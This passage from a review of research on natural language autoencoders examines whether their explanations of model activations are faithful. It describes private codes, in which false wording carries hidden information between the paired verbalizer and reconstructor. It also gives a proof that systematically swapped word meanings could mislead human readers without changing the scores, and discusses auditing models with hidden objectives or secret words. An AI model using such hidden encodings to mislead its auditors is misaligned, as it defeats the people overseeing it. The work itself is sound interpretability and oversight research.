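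The other possibility is that the false statements vary with the text in a way the reconstructor can learn. If Claude tended to invent Portuguese origins for Latin American subjects, the word "Portuguese" would give the reconstructor useful information about the text. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two possibilities, but deleting the final paragraph from the false explanations and measuring how accurate the reconstruction remains would help.

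False statements unrelated to the text disappeared quickly. The researchers added the same sentence to every summary, a version of the Roman senator Cato's demand that Carthage be destroyed. The verbalizer stopped writing it within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, about 12% of the total. When Claude instead wove a love of Carthage into its summaries, mentions of the city fell to 9% of explanations after 100 rounds and 0.6% after 200. Explanations are limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor. Training thus keeps or removes text depending on whether it helps reconstruction, regardless of whether it is true.

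These NLAs were small and trained on only 20,000 documents. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was more accurate: 64% of its claims about themes were judged correct, as were 28% of those about named things and 24% of those about details. But its FVE was lower, at 0.61, so better reconstruction can't explain its greater accuracy.

### Flipping one claim

A high score for a whole explanation doesn't show which of its claims earned the score. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested claims one at a time. Let $h$ be an activation and $\hat{h}$ its reconstruction from the explanation $z$. The reconstruction score is

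$$\tilde{r}(z) = \frac{\cos(\hat{h}, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}},$$

where the floor is the average cosine similarity between reconstructions and activations that they don't belong to. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then changes a single claim $c$ to a different one and leaves the rest of the explanation alone, which gives a new text $z_{\neg c}$. The effect of this flip is

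$$\Delta\tilde{r}(c) = \tilde{r}(z) - \tilde{r}(z_{\neg c}).$$

Dingeto calls a claim grounded if the score drops by more than a threshold $\tau$, such as 0.05.

One of the paper's examples is an artificial story in which Mia is in a forest with a compass. A small NLA described an activation from this story as Mia at the market carrying a mirror, and its score was 0.94. To work through a flip by hand, suppose that the floor is 0.20 and the cosine similarity is 0.952. (These two numbers are invented to match the real score.) Then

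$$\tilde{r}(z) = \frac{0.952 - 0.20}{0.80} = 0.94.$$

Now replace "mirror" with another object and run the reconstructor again. If the cosine similarity falls to 0.864, the new score is 0.83, and

$$\Delta\tilde{r}(\text{mirror}) = 0.94 - 0.83 = 0.11,$$

which is the drop that Dingeto reports. "Mirror" is therefore grounded, although it is false. "Mia" is true, but changing the name lowered the score by only 0.01, so it is not grounded. A flip shows what the reconstructor relies on, and a separate check has to establish whether the claim is true.

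Dingeto tested a real NLA, the publicly released one for Qwen2.5-7B, on ordinary web text. Its explanations had a reconstruction score of 0.84, but of 1,517 specific claims that a language model picked out as important, only 2.1% were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, and 4.2% at 0.02. One model used to flip the claims often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made grounding look about seven times as common, so Dingeto switched to a model whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

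The 2% is a lower bound. A related test based on reconstruction recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. An explanation may also give the same information twice. If it mentions both the Joseon dynasty and Korean history, flipping either one leaves the other in place. Flipping related claims together would show how much this repetition matters.

Changes to the whole explanation show what carries the score:

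| Change to the explanation | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Function words masked | 0.72 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 |

The content words are essential, but nearly any single claim can be changed without much harm to the reconstruction. The reconstructor seems to need the general subject and to depend little on the details. This also reconciles the flips with the earlier result that deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Deleting "Joseon" may remove the general subject, but replacing it with another Korean dynasty preserves it.

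Linear probes recovered specific facts about a third as well as they recovered the general subject, and Dingeto concludes that the details are largely absent from the activation. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the details are hard to read with a linear probe, because an activation almost surely determines its whole prompt, including the details.

### Private codes

With real text, nobody can say exactly which details an activation makes easy to read. Dingeto therefore trained small transformers on 120,000 generated stories that fill in a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The NLA received an activation from a point after the first three but before the last two. The generator picks each item at random, so this activation can't contain the activity or the ending. Here is the whole explanation of Mia's story:

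| Item | Story | Explanation | Drop when flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The largest drop came from "paint", a false claim about something that hadn't happened yet. The word can't describe the activation, so it must carry other information from the verbalizer to the reconstructor, perhaps part of what "forest" or "compass" would have conveyed. Dingeto calls wording a private code when it is false, the reconstruction depends on it, and only the reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer can use it.

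Private codes appeared in all five runs of standard training, three on stories like Mia's and two on stories about a marketplace. Where they appeared, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by 0.30 to 0.80. The average reconstruction scores, 0.71 to 0.86, did not reveal the problem.

To expose the codes, Dingeto trained another reconstructor that had never received the verbalizer's output. With this reconstructor, the share of grounded claims in the affected items fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims remained grounded. A worse reconstructor would have responded less to both true and false claims, so this is strong evidence that the false words had acquired a meaning specific to the original pair.

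The setting may make codes unusually likely. The NLA learned to fill in every item of the template with one of only 8 to 20 words. A verbalizer that must name an activity it has no information about can use the word to send a signal without making its answer less likely to be right. An ordinary NLA can leave such details out, although in practice it invents many.

### Training the target model to be readable

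Dingeto tried two remedies, and both failed. The first rewarded the verbalizer for grounded claims. The reward rose, but a separate audit found no more grounded claims than before. The second trained the target model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions, which was worse because it removed content that probes could previously read.

A third remedy, RECAP, worked. It trains the target model to keep chosen content readable, using small linear classifiers attached to one of its layers. The new loss is

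$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{content}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting text, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{content}}$ is the classifiers' error and $w$ sets its weight. In the artificial stories, this raised the text-prediction loss by only 0.001 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of that loss. New probes could then read the chosen facts perfectly, new NLAs stated them correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared in five runs. The explanation of Mia's story now had her in the forest with a compass, and flipping any of these three facts lowered the score by 0.32 or 0.33.

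RECAP was only partly successful on Pythia-160M, a small model already trained on ordinary text. The content it was meant to keep readable was which of 64 common words had appeared in the last 64 tokens. This raised the loss by about 0.010 nats, which was indistinguishable from zero. New probes detected the words with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. When a new NLA named a word, it was right only 44% to 46% of the time, though this was far better than the 0% to 6% without RECAP. Many of its false claims still affected the reconstruction. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for true claims eliminated the gap between what the probes could detect and what the NLA wrote.

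Dingeto therefore recommends checking the NLA's claims against a probe. On the RECAP model, a probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.965. It still scored 0.952 when an adversary replaced true words with the false ones that best preserved the reconstruction score. Under the same attack, a probe on the ordinary model did no better than guessing.

This protection covers only the chosen content. The RECAP probe had no advantage for words outside the list, and keeping 512 words readable instead of 64 raised the loss by 0.14 to 0.20 nats. Most of the benefit also disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers, though using them on every tenth step preserved much of it. RECAP makes a model somewhat more like SONAR, in that training makes the content readable. Any result therefore describes the newly trained model, and developers can't apply the method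 to a finished one. RECAP also doesn't settle whether the model uses the readable content, since swapping the activations at the chosen layer barely changed what the model did.

### Explanations rewritten by an outsider

Denamganaï looked for private conventions in the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the same model that Dingeto audited. Another language model reworded the explanations of activations from 60 conversations without changing their claims. Denamganaï measured the angle by which the rewording moved each reconstruction, then divided it by the angle to the reconstruction for a different conversation. On this scale, 0 means no damage and 1 means as much damage as using the explanation from a different conversation.

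The rewrites caused a median damage of 0.021, although Denamganaï had predicted substantial damage. Shuffling the words without changing them caused damage of 0.152. However, 5% of the rewrites caused damage above 0.25, and nothing in their wording distinguished them from the rest. The outside model's wording also did slightly more damage than the verbalizer's own substitutions when both changed the same number of words, so a small private component probably remains. That component may be larger than the test suggests, because the outside model was also a version of Qwen2.5-7B and may share tendencies with the verbalizer.

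These results are consistent with Dingeto's for the released NLA, whose explanations kept 89% of their score after a paraphrase in Dingeto's test. The private codes, which may seem to contradict these results, appeared in much smaller NLAs trained for the experiments.

A paraphrase test would also miss many such codes. Rewriting "carrying a mirror" as "holding a looking glass" preserves the false claim. If the reconstructor has learned to treat any mention of a mirror as a sign of a compass, it will treat the paraphrase the same way. Reconstruction that survives paraphrasing is good evidence against a code in the exact wording, but weak evidence against one in the claims themselves. The NLAs that started from false descriptions may have had a code in their claims.

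An independent reconstructor is a better test for codes, and Denamganaï tried this by swapping the reconstructors of the Qwen NLA and an NLA for Gemma-3-12B. Each reconstructor had to use an explanation to pick out a true description of a conversation from slightly altered copies. On Qwen's explanations, Gemma's reconstructor did about as well as Qwen's own. On Gemma's explanations, Gemma's own reconstructor did 12.2 percentage points better than Qwen's, but Qwen's did better when the true description was paraphrased. Both reconstructors did badly on this task, so the comparison can't rule out codes, but it gives no sign of a large one in Qwen's NLA.

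Denamganaï also proves that no reconstruction score could rule them out. Let $V$ be the verbalizer, $R$ the reconstructor and $\sigma$ any consistent, reversible change to the text, such as exchanging "reward" and "penalty" everywhere. If the verbalizer makes this exchange and the reconstructor undoes it, then

$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V.$$

Every reconstruction is the same as before, but a human reader now gets the opposite meaning. The proof shows only that this could happen. In a real NLA, the warm start and the penalty for drifting from it favour the ordinary meanings of words.

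### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests the wrong thing even when every word has its usual meaning. The reconstructor needs text that identifies the activation, but the text doesn't have to explain what the activation does in the model. Šekrst and Geld imagine an explanation with two claims, first that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and second that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the listed words are enough to identify the activation, deleting the second claim wouldn't change the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction.

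They contrast this with an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas was active before the model answered "Austin". When researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the original feature were unrelated to the state, the swap would probably not have produced California's capital. A reconstruction score doesn't test a prediction like this. It could be equally high for "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State", although only the first phrase indicates how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

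One objection is that the descriptive words do matter, because editing "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation changed the rhyme that Opus wrote. Šekrst and Geld reply that "mouse" also locates a different activation. The researchers learned what that activation does by steering the model, and could not have learned it from the reconstruction score.

They also cite Anthropic's own tests of deleting claims from explanations. Deleting false claims related to the text worsened the score more than deleting unrelated false claims, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness to the subject. The share of false claims also stayed flat during training, although a score that reliably penalised falsehood should have reduced it. But these tests covered only claims about the input, not claims about what the model is doing.

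The Carthage experiments weaken one part of the argument, because reinforcement learning quickly removed text that took up space without helping reconstruction. If claims about a model's intentions survive training, many of them probably help the reconstructor in some way. But the NLAs with a false start show that claims can help without being true, so the main point still holds.

Denamganaï gives evidence that identifying an activation is much easier than getting the details right. A language model read an NLA explanation and picked one of up to nine short descriptions of the conversation, only one of which was correct. The measure of success was

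$$\text{gain} = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0},$$

where $A$ is the average share of wrong descriptions ranked below the correct one, with ties counting as half. $A_0$ is the same share when the explanation comes from an unrelated conversation. It is needed because the edited descriptions can give themselves away through odd wording.

| What the judge read | Wrong descriptions from other conversations (%) | One or two claims altered (%) |
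|---|---|---|
| Explanation from Qwen's NLA | 73 | 12 |
| The conversation itself | 95 | 99.7 |

For the altered claims, the judge with Qwen's explanations had $A = 0.615$ and $A_0 = 0.563$, a gain of $0.052 / 0.437 \approx 12\%$. With explanations from Gemma's NLA, the gain was about 26%.

So the explanations usually showed which conversation an activation came from but seldom helped with a particular detail. They were not necessarily false, since each described a single activation near the end of a conversation and may have left out the altered detail. An auditor who reads explanations at many tokens, as Anthropic recommends, might do better.

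Šekrst and Geld want NLA reports to separate statements that identify an activation from statements about what it does, and to treat the latter as hypotheses until an independent test supports them. They also want stronger evidence when a mistake would have serious consequences. As a quick test, they suggest editing a claim about the activation's role and steering the model with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited text. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support the claim. If steering changes the model's behaviour, it may have added content that wasn't there before, which is their own objection to the "penalty" experiment.

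### Can an NLA reveal more than the input text?

A true explanation can still be of little use if a reader could have written it from the input text alone. Li and colleagues studied this problem before NLAs existed, using two other methods that turn activations into text. LIT trains a language model to answer questions about activations, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without further training. The questions were about facts related to something in the input, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a baseline, the same language model answered from the input text alone.

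| Average accuracy | LIT | Patchscopes | Input text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the baseline on average. Li and colleagues then trained another model to recover the input text from Llama's activations and answered the questions from this recovered text. The results were similar to LIT's on most of the six kinds of question, so LIT could also have been recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge. In another experiment, they gave the verbalizer and the target model different knowledge. The verbalizer tended to answer from its own knowledge even when the target lacked it, so its answers described the target incorrectly.

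These experiments show that the benchmarks can't establish whether a verbalizer reveals anything beyond the text, not that verbalizers never do. A suitable test needs a fact that is in the target model's weights but not in its input or in the verbalizer. According to Denamganaï's analysis, activations can help here because someone who doesn't know the weights can learn about them from the activations, whereas someone who does could already compute the activations from the text.

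Taboo models, which are model organisms trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, come close to this. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies existing, unchanged NLAs to them, so the verbalizer comes from a model without the secret. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) instead gives NLAs the difference between a taboo model's activations and those of the original model. The NLAs recovered the secret word for most of the models, and training them further on such differences improved the results for taboo models not used in that training.

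This is the best evidence so far that an NLA can reveal something that isn't written in the text. However, the word might still be guessable from the hints. Bazzani and Mossing found that explanations named the word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else, before the model had written that turn's hints. This makes guessing from the hints less likely, but a more direct control would be to test whether a language model can guess the word from the same text.

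Mossing, who also worked on the original NLA paper, and Bazzani partly concede these criticisms in their reply. They agree that an NLA could satisfy its objective by repeating the input word for word, and they want future work to bring the objective closer to what auditors need. They defend the method by pointing out that Qwen answered questions about authors better when it read NLA explanations instead of the texts. But Claude Opus 4.8 answered much more accurately than Qwen from the texts alone, so a stronger reader had less need of an NLA.

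Bazzani and Mossing also cite an experiment in which NLAs and several other methods for reading activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. However, the linear probe in Denamganaï's hint test did find some of this information, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma on one set of questions.

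The developers also reply, more generally, that they never treated reconstruction as proof. They use explanations to suggest hypotheses, which they then confirm in other ways, as when they found the faulty training data behind the answers in Russian. Šekrst and Geld accept this but point out that such confirmation is hardest to get in the cases that matter most. No training record can show whether Opus believes that someone is testing it, and when a deployed model has a hidden objective, researchers have no known answer to check an explanation against.
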